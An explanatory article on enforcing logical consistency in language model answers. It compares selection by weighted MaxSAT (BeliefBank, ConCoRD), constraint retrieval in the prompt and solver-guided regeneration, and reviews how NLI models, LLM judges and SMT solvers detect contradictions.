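# Enforcing logical consistency on language model outputs: selection, rules in the prompt and regeneration compared

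## Contradictory answers and three ways to repair them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give answers that each look plausible but contradict one another. A set of answers is logically consistent if all of them could be true at once. Since at least 2021, researchers have been building systems that check answers for consistency while a model is in use and repair them when they are inconsistent.

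*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives an often-repeated example. Macaw, then a leading question-answering model, answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?". The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) classifies this as a failure of transitivity, the rule that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. The third answer is wrong on its own, but because it also conflicts with the other two, a user can't tell which of the three to rely on.

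A statement is a sentence that is either true or false, such as "a sparrow is a bird". Answering yes or no to a question amounts to asserting a statement or its negation. A constraint is a rule linking the truth of several statements, such as "if X is a bird, X has feet". Statements and constraints are satisfiable if they can all be true at once. Macaw's answers that the sparrow is a bird, that birds have feet and that the sparrow has no feet are not satisfiable together, although any two of them are.

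A hard constraint must never be broken, while a soft one can be broken for a penalty. In Mitchell and colleagues' system, a hard constraint requires exactly one answer to each question, and soft constraints link the answers to different questions. The links are soft because they come from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither, and is sometimes wrong. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a rule that dogs have tails, with a penalty of 0.8 for any dog without one. Some dogs have no tail, so a true set of answers can break a soft constraint. If a hard constraint is true, breaking it means that at least one answer is wrong.

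### Two measures of inconsistency

The conditional violation rate, written τ, goes back to Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*. In the form that Kassner and colleagues gave it,

τ = (constraints violated) ÷ (constraints whose condition the model accepts),

and consistency is 1 − τ. Suppose a model answers that a sparrow is a bird, has wings, has no feet, is not a fish and has no gills, and that four constraints apply to such answers:

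| Constraint | Does the model accept the condition? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If X is a bird, X has feet | Yes | Violated |
| If X is a bird, X has wings | Yes | Satisfied |
| If X is a bird, X is not a fish | Yes | Satisfied |
| If X is a fish, X has gills | No | Not counted |

One violation among three applicable constraints gives τ = 1/3 and a consistency of 2/3. The count excludes the rule about fish because it holds trivially for anything the model classifies as not a fish. Including it would lower τ to 1/4, and adding a hundred more rules about fish and trees would push τ towards zero without changing any of the model's answers.

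The measured rate of inconsistency depends a good deal on which pairs are in the denominator. Li and colleagues tested an NLI model on the rule that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. The model's predictions broke the rule on 18.1% of all test pairs, and on 59.6% of the pairs where it had predicted a contradiction in at least one direction.

The set consistency rate is the share of question bundles in which a model's answers are consistent with each other and with the premises they are based on. For *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 case files, short scenarios about matters such as scheduling or access control, and gave each model bundles of about five related questions. The model labels each queried statement as entailed by the case file, contradicted by it, or unknown.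 A program then turns each label into a commitment, a formal statement that the model must accept given its answer. "Entailed" adds the statement, "contradicted" adds its negation and "unknown" adds nothing. A bundle passes if a solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can all be true together, finds no contradiction among the premises and all the commitments.

This score is all-or-nothing. The sparrow answers in the table, where τ is 1/3, would fail if the rules were hard. The check includes the premises, so an answer that contradicts the case file makes its bundle fail even if it agrees with every other answer. A model could score a perfect 1.0 by labelling everything unknown, so Salla and colleagues tracked the share of "unknown" answers. It stayed at about 17–19% with and without their repair.

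### Accuracy, paraphrases and voting

Consistency is a relation between answers, so a program can check it without knowing the right ones. Accuracy compares each answer with the facts. A model can therefore be consistent and still be wrong. If it answered that the sparrow is a fish, has gills and has no feet or wings, it would have τ = 0 on the four constraints above, but every answer would be false. A model can also be accurate on most questions and still be inconsistent. Li and colleagues tested an NLI model that scored about 90% on a standard test. They gave it triples of sentences and selected those where, by its own labels, the first entailed the second and the second contradicted the third. In about 46% of these, it failed to label the first as contradicting the third. How closely consistency and accuracy are related in practice has to be measured.

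Agreement between paraphrases is a narrower property. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to a question that should leave the answer the same, such as rewording, from changes that should alter the answer in a corresponding way. Models often fail even when a question is only reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models and found that average accuracy typically differed by no more than five percentage points between the original questions and their paraphrases. Yet in the worst case, 47% of paraphrase sets contained answers with different grades, for example one correct and one incorrect. For GPT-4.1, the share ranged from 8% on a set of competition mathematics problems to 30% on short factual questions. A model could pass this test and still fail on the sparrow example by answering no to the question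 about feet in every wording.

Readers are most likely to confuse logical consistency with the technique in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which samples many worked answers to one question and returns the most common final answer. The paper sampled 40 answers per question in its main experiments, and the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote compares only answers to the same question, so it can leave contradictions between answers to different questions. If 14 of 20 sampled answers to whether a sparrow has feet are "no", the vote returns "no", which still conflicts with the other two answers.

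Salla and colleagues measured the effect on bundles. With DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, voting over 20 samples per question raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86 but raised the set consistency rate only from 0.56 to 0.63, leaving more than a third of the bundles contradictory. Checking the answers against each other and repairing the conflicts brought the rate to 0.94, with accuracy at 0.85.

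### How far the problem persists in recent models

Macaw is an old and small model, and one might expect its successors to have outgrown such slips. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested this with 350 families of questions, each made of a base question and four rewrites. One base question states that if it is raining the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The rewrites apply known logical operations:

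- The contrapositive turns the rule around: if the ground is not wet, it is not raining.
- Double negation asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.
- Negation flipping asks whether the ground is not wet, so the correct answer changes from yes to no.
- De Morgan's laws turn "not both A and B" into "not A or not B", and quantifier rewriting does something similar for "all" and "some". Both apply only to some families.
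- The passive voice changes the grammar and leaves the logic alone. It serves as the control: if a model stumbled over any unfamiliar wording, it should stumble here too.

Models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct. The table gives the results in per cent. "High" marks runs with reasoning effort set to high.

| Model | Base question correct | All five correct | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
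|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (high) | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini handled 98.7% of the passive rewrites, which serve as the control, and 72.4% of the contrapositives, so unfamiliar wording cannot be the main cause of its failures. The contrapositive also requires an extra step of inference, which makes it a somewhat harder question even though it is logically equivalent. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the passive voice caused about as many failures as the contrapositive, so the control does not show that logic is the cause. o4-mini, an older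 OpenAI model designed for step-by-step reasoning, did best by a wide margin.

The family score mixes accuracy with consistency, which affects how one result should be read. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's score from 50% to 94% on families with nested negations but lowered it from 92% to 20% on families about "all" and "some". On the "all" and "some" families, the model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, 24 of them base questions. Much of that is excessive caution. A model that gave this answer to all five versions of a question would be consistent, yet the score would count it as inconsistent. GPT-5.4-mini's 60.3% is clearer evidence of inconsistency. The model got 98.9% of base questions right, so in nearly all the families it failed, it answered the base question correctly but got an equivalent question or the negation wrong.

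Newer models still sometimes contradict themselves when a question is negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". A model that still answers "Madrid" contradicts its first answer. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Few people ask such questions, so these figures are better evidence of how models process the word "not" than of how often users meet a contradiction.

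Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. For example, he asked a model in separate calls how likely a claim is, how likely its source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is if the source is careful or careless. The average of the last two figures, weighted by how likely the source is to be careful or careless, has to equal the first. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 the gap averaged less than two percentage points, which leaves little to repair on this kind of question. Other models in current use have more to repair. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed gaps typically equivalent to seven to nine points for a probability near one half, and these persisted when he reworded the questions.

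### Three repairs of the sparrow answers

Selection, also called post-processing, works only with answers the model has already produced. The system holds "yes" and "no" as candidates for each of the three questions, along with the model's confidence in each. It adds the constraints and looks for the combination with the smallest total penalty. If the model had high confidence that sparrows are birds and low confidence in its answer about their feet, flipping the last answer to "yes" gives the smallest penalty. If its confidence was highest for the answer that sparrows have no feet, the same procedure can flip the answer about sparrows being birds to "no". A variant deletes an answer instead of flipping it.

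Constraint retrieval adds relevant rules and earlier answers to the prompt before the model answers. For the question about the sparrow's feet, the system finds "a sparrow is a bird" and "birds have feet" in its store and puts both into the prompt. In an example from Kassner and colleagues, Macaw answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no once the prompt included a reminder that swallows are not fish. Such a reminder may not change the model's answer, and the system adds earlier answers to the prompt whether they are right or wrong.

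Regeneration asks the model to answer again when its first answers contradict each other. A program translates the three sparrow answers into commitments, a solver finds that they cannot all be true, and the model receives a report naming the ones that clash. The model may now say that the sparrow has feet, or it may withdraw one of the other two answers, and the solver checks the new set in the same way. Salla and colleagues allow two such attempts per question. If both fail, their system drops the offending commitment and returns "unknown", so a user might learn that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but not whether the sparrow has feet.

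## How a system finds a conflict between answers

Every method repairs answers only when its detector reports a conflict, so any contradiction the detector misses stays in place. A false alarm triggers a needless repair, which may replace a correct answer with a wrong one or with "unknown". Existing systems look for conflicts using hand-written rules, an NLI model that compares answers in pairs, a language model that judges the whole set, or a solver that checks formulas extracted from the answers.

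### Hand-written rules

BeliefBank, the 2021 system by Kassner and colleagues, uses a fixed list of if-then rules like those about the sparrow. Mitchell and colleagues, who reused its data, count 4,060 such rules, gathered by hand from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense knowledge. Their questions come from templates, such as "Is it true that a lion is able to drink liquids?", so a program can identify the entity and property each answer concerns. The program looks up the rules whose conditions the answers meet and outputs the ones they break, each with its penalty.

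The typical error is a missed conflict, because the program can't detect a contradiction that no rule covers. False alarms occur only where a rule has exceptions, such as when a dog has no tail. BeliefBank's rules apply to 85 entities. A system for shift rotas or contracts would need a new list of rules, and free-text answers would first have to be converted into the fixed form that the rules use.

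### NLI models run on pairs of answers

Mitchell and colleagues use a natural language inference (NLI) model to estimate the logical relations between answers, so nobody has to specify them by hand. A small language model first turns each question and answer into a statement. In their example, a model gives Tbilisi as the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. The NLI model takes the two statements and outputs a label, here "contradiction", with a probability. The system discards any label whose probability falls below a threshold tuned on separate questions. A higher threshold removes more false alarms but also discards more real conflicts.

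The number of pairs grows quickly because n statements form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose the NLI model has a 2% chance of wrongly labelling each consistent pair as a contradiction, independently of the other pairs, and that one such label is enough to flag the whole set. Ten consistent statements form 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60%. With 30 consistent statements, which form 435 pairs, a false alarm is practically certain.

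*Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) reports results that fit this pattern. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, checked sets of questions and answers for contradictions, such as one where a desk is brown but the answer to "is desk pink?" is "yes". Every inconsistent set contained a pair that clashed directly, so a perfect pairwise checker would have scored 1 on the paper's measure, which weights consistent and inconsistent sets equally. GPT-4o scored 0.57 when it judged pairs and 0.93 when it saw the whole set. Calling every set inconsistent would have scored 0.42, and the pairwise checks leaned heavily towards that verdict.

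### Why pairwise checks cannot suffice

Better NLI models would raise fewer false alarms, but even a perfect one would miss some conflicts. Suppose a model answers that Ana arrived before Ben, Ben before Cleo, and Cleo before Ana. Any two of these answers can be true together:

| Pair of answers | An order of arrival that satisfies both |
|---|---|
| Ana before Ben, Ben before Cleo | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
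| Ben before Cleo, Cleo before Ana | Ben, Cleo, Ana |
| Cleo before Ana, Ana before Ben | Cleo, Ana, Ben |

All three together would put Ana before herself.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that for every N of three or more, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. The construction amounts to placing N guests in N − 1 rooms, with one claim for each pair of guests that the two sleep in different rooms. Two rooms are enough to satisfy any two of the claims, but satisfying all of them takes N rooms.

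Checking larger groups does not solve the problem either. With four guests and three rooms, there are six claims, one for each pair of guests, that the two have different rooms. If any one claim is removed, those two guests can share a room and the other five claims can all be true. A checker that examined every group of five would therefore miss the conflict among all six.

He and colleagues' parity example shows how a verdict can depend on every single claim. Picture N lamps in a ring, each on or off. One claim for each neighbouring pair states that the two lamps are in the same state or in opposite states. In symbols, the claims are

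zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ ⊕ xᵢ for i = 1, …, N, with zₙ₊₁ = z₁ for n = N.

Here zᵢ is the state of lamp i (0 or 1), and xᵢ is 0 for "same" and 1 for "opposite". The operation ⊕ adds its inputs and gives 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. A full trip round the ring has to end in the state where it began, so the claims can all be true exactly when the number of "opposite" claims is even. Switching any one claim between "same" and "opposite" changes whether they can all be true, so a detector that misreads just one claim in a ring of a hundred gets the wrong result.

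These constructed examples prove that some conflicts involve more than two answers, but not that such conflicts are common. In one of He and colleagues' two main test sets, every planted contradiction is a pair. Background knowledge can also reduce a larger conflict to a pair. The three sparrow answers contradict each other only when taken together, but an NLI model that has learned that birds have feet may flag "a sparrow is a bird" and "a sparrow has no feet" as contradictory without the third answer. Background knowledge doesn't help in this way with the Ana, Ben and Cleo example. Pairwise checking is probably weakest on schedules, rankings and budgets, where conflicts involve chains of answers.

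### A language model as judge of the whole set

A language model can read all the answers in one prompt and judge whether they can be true together. It takes plain text, so nobody has to write rules or formulas, and it returns a verdict, sometimes with a list of the answers at fault. It can in principle detect conflicts among three or more answers.

In practice, a language model detects some of these conflicts. Song and colleagues built a second test set that includes conflicts beyond pairs, such as "Either the train arrives at 8 AM or it arrives at 9 AM" combined with two statements that each rule out one of the times. GPT-4o scored 0.71 on whole sets and 0.49 on pairs. A much smaller model that they trained for the task scored above 0.94 on both test sets when trained on examples of both kinds. When trained on only one kind, it scored between 0.43 and 0.51 on the other, little better than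 calling everything inconsistent. Such a detector needs fresh examples for new material, although 100 or 200 of them recovered much of the lost score.

The judge's usual error is to detect a conflict but flag too many answers. When GPT-4o had to name the answers at fault, it found 98.5% of them, but about 15% of those it named were not at fault. In work by He and colleagues, models had to return the largest consistent subset of about 30 claims. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, kept 98% of the claims it should have kept on one test set but only 57% on the other, where the contradictions came from small factual edits.

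### Extraction into formulas and a solver

In the fourth approach, a language model translates the answers into logical formulas and a solver checks them for conflicts. In the system by Salla and colleagues, the model answers a question and then receives a second prompt asking which atom its answer implies. An atom is a statement with no logical parts, such as "Bob works on Tuesday". A program then standardises the names in the model's reply, so that every reference to Bob uses the same name, and passes the formulas to the solver. A SAT solver is enough when every variable is true or false, but times and capacities need an SMT solver, which also handles numbers.

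For the three arrivals, the formulas are a < b, b < c and c < a, where each letter stands for an arrival time. Given these formulas, an SMT solver outputs "unsatisfiable". On the kinds of formulas that Salla and colleagues use, the solver is always correct if it finishes within their 30-second time limit. Nearly all the errors therefore come from the translation.

Some translation errors stop the solver from running. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a paper on training small models to use an SMT solver, reports that the untrained model spent ten turns rewriting an 80-line formula for a puzzle with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people. The model kept making the same mistakes, including an undeclared name and misplaced parentheses. These errors are at least easy to notice, because the solver rejects the input.

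The premises can also contradict each other, and then every answer appears to be wrong. The trained model in *Sequent-Prover* identified a sign of this when a statement and its negation both conflicted with the premises. It then checked the premises alone and found that they were contradictory. A detector that skips this check will send good answers to repair when the fault is in the source document.

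Many answers have only a partly logical structure. A moderation policy may depend on whether a message is "addressed at a group", which no formula can settle. In *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026), a language model decides whether each such clause is true of the message, and an SMT solver works out what the verdicts jointly imply. The logic is then reliable, but the result can still be wrong if the model misreads a clause.

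### Minimal conflict sets and unsat cores

To repair a contradiction, the system must also identify which answers conflict. A minimal conflict set, called a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) in the technical literature, is a group of statements that cannot all be true, though the rest can be if any one is removed. Suppose the model adds a fourth answer, that Dan arrived last. The four answers are inconsistent, but the minimal conflict set contains only the three about Ana, Ben and Cleo. Withdrawing any of those three resolves the contradiction, but withdrawing the answer about Dan does not.

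One set of answers can contain several minimal conflict sets of different sizes, so a minimal conflict set is not necessarily the smallest one. If the model also answers that Ben arrived before Ana, that answer and "Ana arrived before Ben" form a minimal conflict set of two, while the original three answers still form another. "Ana arrived before Ben" belongs to both sets, so withdrawing it resolves both conflicts. In one of He and colleagues' test sets, each case has on average 4.8 minimal conflict sets among about 34 claims, and the maximum is 28 sets.

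When a solver finds formulas unsatisfiable, it can return an unsat core, a subset that is already unsatisfiable. The core need not be minimal, so all four answers about Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan would qualify under Salla and colleagues' definition. A system can shrink a core by removing one statement at a time and using the solver to check whether the rest is still unsatisfiable. If it is, the statement stays out; otherwise it goes back in. Once every statement has been tested, those that remain form a minimal conflict set. Without this step, a report to the model could include the answer about Dan in the conflict and prompt the model to change an answer that was fine.

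In Salla and colleagues' system, the core lists only commitments and never premises from the case file, so a conflict set can consist of a single answer. A language model used as a judge doesn't produce a core, but He and colleagues' QXR algorithm can find a minimal conflict set by having the judge check smaller and smaller groups of answers.

### How extraction fails

Salla and colleagues report that their extraction is 92.75% accurate. Two annotators checked whether each extracted commitment matched the model's answer, with no extra variables or missing atoms. However, the paper gives two different sample sizes. The text describes 100 cases, 25 from each of four domains, with eight failures, or 92% accuracy. The table lists 40 cases per domain, with 148 of 160 correct, or 92.5% accuracy and twelve failures. The 92.75% figure is the average of the table's four rounded percentages. All three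 figures are close to 93%, but the sample size and the number of failures are uncertain.

The eight failures described in the text fall into three types:

- Four had spurious variables. For example, a question about whether an employee can join a project "while maintaining resource constraints" may produce variables that the answer never committed to. If the formula says "Bob's Tuesday shift" where the other formulas say "Bob on Tuesday", the solver treats the two as unrelated and can miss a conflict between them.
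- Three lacked an atom that followed from several steps of reasoning. The solver then checks less than the answer asserted, which again tends to hide a conflict.
- One had the wrong polarity, in a question about a hypothetical situation. If "Bob is not on Tuesday" becomes "Bob is on Tuesday", the solver may report a conflict that doesn't exist or overlook one that does.

Salla and colleagues state that their system fell back on "unknown" after every failed extraction, so none produced a false verdict. This is plausible for formulas that the solver cannot parse, but the system has no obvious way to detect a well-formed formula with the wrong polarity. They also acknowledge in their limitations section that extraction noise can produce spurious verdicts in both directions.

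With an error rate of 7% per answer, about three in ten bundles of five answers contain at least one bad extraction if the errors are independent. The extraction task in this study was also fairly easy and left less room for error than free-text answers would, because the model had already reduced its answer to one of three labels about a given statement.

### How well models detect contradictions unaided

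*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026), a benchmark, reports the most discouraging recent result. Each problem gives a chain of five rules (if A then B, if B then C, and so on), the fact that A holds, and a statement that C is false. The model has to state whether the end of the chain is true, false or indeterminate, and only "indeterminate" counts as correct. Each problem uses random, meaningless names instead of letters and includes at least one irrelevant rule as a distraction.

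Five small instruction-tuned models, which reply without a long reasoning phase, each scored zero in 40 trials. All five had followed a consistent chain of 128 steps without error. Two larger models of the same type got one answer right in 640 trials. Nine models trained to reason at length scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

Part of this failure may come from the prompt, which has no instruction to answer "indeterminate" when the premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "true" is a defensible answer. The zeros show that these models do not point out a contradiction when asked about something else, but they might still find it if asked to look. Islam and colleagues also tested only models that run on a single consumer graphics card.

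*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) tested a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with explicit instructions to look for contradictions. The test stories were up to about 100,000 words long and contained planted pairs of contradictory statements. The model reported 119 of the 120 contradictions in the right category, even when the two statements were about 100,000 words apart. An earlier, weaker judge had found 93% in shorter stories and only 53% in longer ones. The planted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so the result may not extend to subtle contradictions.

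The same experiment also produced false alarms. In 24 stories the inserted statements were consistent with each other, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro still reported the contradiction it was looking for in 25% of them. It reported some kind of error in 79%, mostly a shift in style, which the inserted text may really have caused.

Research papers are a more natural test. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 found five contradictions that the human evaluator had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found three. GPT-5 also reported two contradictions that it had invented or misread. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported one, claiming that the figures for a subgroup did not add up although its own calculation showed that they did. None of the models detected that one paper was inconsistent about which mice it had used.

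Older models made both kinds of error often. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 449 documents with one contradictory sentence each and 442 with none. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o check sets of its own answers to related questions, which is closer to what a repair system has to do. The table compares these results with those for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

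| Model and task | Conflicts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, its own answers | 61% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, documents | 24% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, documents, after reviewing its verdict | 33% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, documents | 38% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, documents, after reviewing its verdict | 73% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, planted contradictions in stories | 1% | 25% |

Both older models reported conflicts less often after a second look at the verdict. For GPT-4o this was a reasonable tradeoff, because it prevented far more false alarms than it caused missed conflicts, but Llama 3.2 mostly stopped finding contradictions. Even when GPT-4o correctly flagged a document on its first attempt, it quoted the contradictory sentence only 70% of the time.

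False alarms matter more when contradictions are rare. If 5% of documents contain one, GPT-4o's rates without review produce about ten false alarms for every real conflict it finds, and its rates with review produce about four. In Salla and colleagues' bundles, where 44% of DeepSeek-R1's answer sets were inconsistent before repair, the rates without review would produce two false alarms for every three real conflicts. A detector that is good enough for dense bundles of related questions could therefore do more harm than good in ordinary use, where most of the answers it sends to repair would already be consistent.

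## Selecting a consistent set from candidate answers

Selection resolves a conflict by choosing which of the model's existing answers to reject. BeliefBank and several later systems formulate this choice as an optimisation problem called weighted MaxSAT.

### Weighted MaxSAT and the sparrow

A weighted MaxSAT problem consists of statements and weighted constraints on them. A solver assigns true or false to each statement to minimize the total weight of the broken constraints. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) describes a common variant, weighted partial MaxSAT, which also allows hard constraints that cannot be broken.

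BeliefBank needs to satisfy the rules while changing as few of the model's answers as possible, especially the confident ones. Kassner and colleagues combined the two aims by treating each answer as one more soft constraint. If the model answers with confidence 0.9 that a poodle is a dog, then "a poodle is a dog" becomes a constraint with weight 0.9, and flipping the answer costs 0.9. The rule that dogs have tails becomes "a poodle has a tail, or a poodle is not a dog", with its penalty of 0.8 as the weight. The solver minimises

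total penalty = (confidence in each flipped answer) + (weight of each broken rule).

Suppose the model answers that a sparrow is a bird, with confidence 0.9, and that it has no feet, with confidence 0.6. The rule that birds have feet has weight 0.8. The table shows the penalty for each possible choice, first with these numbers and then with one confidence changed. Bold marks the lowest penalty in each column.

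| Choice | Original numbers | "No feet" raised to 0.85 | "Is a bird" lowered to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both answers and break the rule | 0.8 | **0.8** | 0.8 |
| Flip "no feet" | **0.6** | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Flip "is a bird" | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.5** |
| Flip both answers | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.1 |

With the original numbers, the solver flips "no feet", and all the answers are then correct. When the model's confidence in "no feet" is higher, breaking the rule carries the lowest penalty, so the contradiction stays. MaxSAT with soft constraints therefore doesn't guarantee a consistent result. In the last column, the solver flips the wrong answer, which leaves "not a bird" and "no feet". These answers are consistent, but both are false.

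BeliefBank multiplies all the confidences by a scaling factor to balance them against the rules. A factor of 0.5 would resolve the middle case, because the penalty for flipping "no feet" would then be 0.425, compared with 0.8 for breaking the rule. It wouldn't help in the last case, where flipping "is a bird" would still have the lowest penalty, at 0.25. Scaling changes how readily the solver flips answers, but between these two it still flips the one with the lower confidence.

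### BeliefBank's data and results

Kassner and colleagues list 2,612 rules: 1,836 implications and 388 pairs of mutually exclusive categories, such as birds and fish, with two rules for each pair. Mitchell and colleagues count 4,060, possibly because the lower count leaves out weaker rules that run backwards. One such rule is that anything with a tail is a dog, a cat or another animal with a tail. Without backward rules, the solver could satisfy every implication by making all the statements false.

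The test covers 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. Annotators labelled some of them by hand, and a program derived the remaining labels from the same rules that the solver enforces. A more consistent set of answers is therefore likely to match the labels better, and the accuracy gains would probably be smaller on independently labelled facts.

The model was Macaw, and the solver was Z3. Kassner and colleagues asked the questions in ten batches, and after each batch they ran the solver on all the answers collected so far. Most of the statements are false, so a system could get a high percentage right by always answering no. They therefore scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true statements that received a "yes".

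| | F1, first batch | F1, all ten batches | Consistency, all ten batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw's own answers | 69.2 | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| After the solver | 72.3 | 85.8 | 96.0 |

The gain in F1 grew from 3 points to more than 16 as answers accumulated, because more rules apply with each new answer. Also adding earlier answers to the prompt raised the final F1 by less than one point.

Macaw's errors also suited this kind of repair. It answered yes to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its "yes" answers were correct. It accepted, for instance, that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules about mutually exclusive categories catch many such errors. For example, Macaw accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. It also accepted that a pine is a tree, so flipping "plant" would have broken the rule that trees are plants, along with many others. The solver flipped "vertebrate"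 because that carried a smaller penalty.

Correct answers have a similar effect on their neighbours. In a brief test, a person corrected all the wrong answers left after the first batch, an average of six. The final F1 and consistency each rose by two points beyond the gain from the corrections themselves.

### ConCoRD: estimating the constraints

ConCoRD, a 2022 system by Mitchell and colleagues, replaces BeliefBank's hand-written rules with relations that an NLI model finds between pairs of statements. It also handles questions with more than two possible answers. The base model produces several candidate answers to each question, each with a probability, and the NLI model compares candidates for different questions. If two statements entail each other, ConCoRD treats them as equivalent. It discards relations whose probability is below a threshold, λ, and a MaxSAT solver then searches for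 the best combination of candidates.

To define "best", ConCoRD gives each combination a score by multiplying numbers called factors:

- A candidate with probability p contributes p/(1 − p) if the system selects it and 1 if not.
- A relation with NLI probability q contributes 1 if the combination satisfies it and 1 − q if the combination breaks it.
- Each question contributes 1 if it has exactly one answer and 0 otherwise, which rules out every other combination.

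Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to Tbilisi and 0.4 to Kabul as the capital of Afghanistan, and 0.9 to Tbilisi and 0.1 to another city as the capital of Georgia. The NLI model gives a probability of 0.95 that the two Tbilisi answers contradict each other.

| Capital of Afghanistan | Capital of Georgia | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 9 × 0.05 | 0.675 |
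| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.667 × 9 × 1 | 6.0 |
| Tbilisi | Another city | 1.5 × 0.111 × 1 | 0.167 |
| Kabul | Another city | 0.667 × 0.111 × 1 | 0.074 |

ConCoRD returns Kabul and Tbilisi, both correct. The confident answer about Georgia has overruled the less confident one about Afghanistan.

Maximising a product is equivalent to minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of its factors, so the problem has the same form as BeliefBank's. In this sum, keeping the contradiction adds a penalty of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, while switching from Tbilisi to Kabul adds ln(1.5/0.667), or about 0.8. A factor of 0 becomes an infinite penalty, which makes the one-answer rule a hard constraint. Very confident answers also have more weight than in BeliefBank. Raising a probability p from 0.9 to 0.99 barely changes a BeliefBank weight, but it raises the logarithm of p/(1 − p) from 2.2 to 4.6.

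#### The parameter β and the entailment correction

The parameter β sets the balance between the base model and the NLI model. ConCoRD raises the factors for answers to the power β and the factors for relations to the power 1 − β. At β = 1 it returns the base model's top answers unchanged, and at β = 0 the base model's probabilities have no effect. In the example above, ConCoRD switches to Kabul only if β is below about 0.79. For the BeliefBank questions, Mitchell and colleagues tuned β to 0.753 for a smaller version of Macaw and 0.804 for a larger one. With the larger model's setting, ConCoRD would have kept Tbilisi as the answer for both countries.

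A second adjustment concerns statements with many consequences. Suppose "a sparrow is a bird" entails ten other statements, each with an NLI probability of 0.9, and the model accepts nine of them but rejects one. Keeping "a sparrow is a bird" breaks one relation and multiplies the score by 0.1. Rejecting it breaks no relation, because an implication with a false condition is always true. The nine consequences that the model accepted therefore add no support for keeping the statement.

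The entailment correction keeps the factor of 1 only when both statements are true. A broken relation still gives 1 − q, but a relation that holds only because its condition is false now gives √(1 − q). Keeping "a sparrow is a bird" still multiplies the score by 0.1, but rejecting it multiplies the score by (√0.1)¹⁰, or 0.00001. The correction raised F1 for the larger Macaw from 0.886 to 0.931. It brought smaller gains in most other settings and lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 80.4% in one test on questions about images.

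#### ConCoRD's results

On BeliefBank's questions, Mitchell and colleagues compared ConCoRD with a version that used BeliefBank's own rules instead of the NLI model's relations.

| | Macaw alone | ConCoRD | Supplied rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Macaw, F1 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| Smaller Macaw, consistency | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.934 |
| Larger Macaw, F1 | 0.855 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
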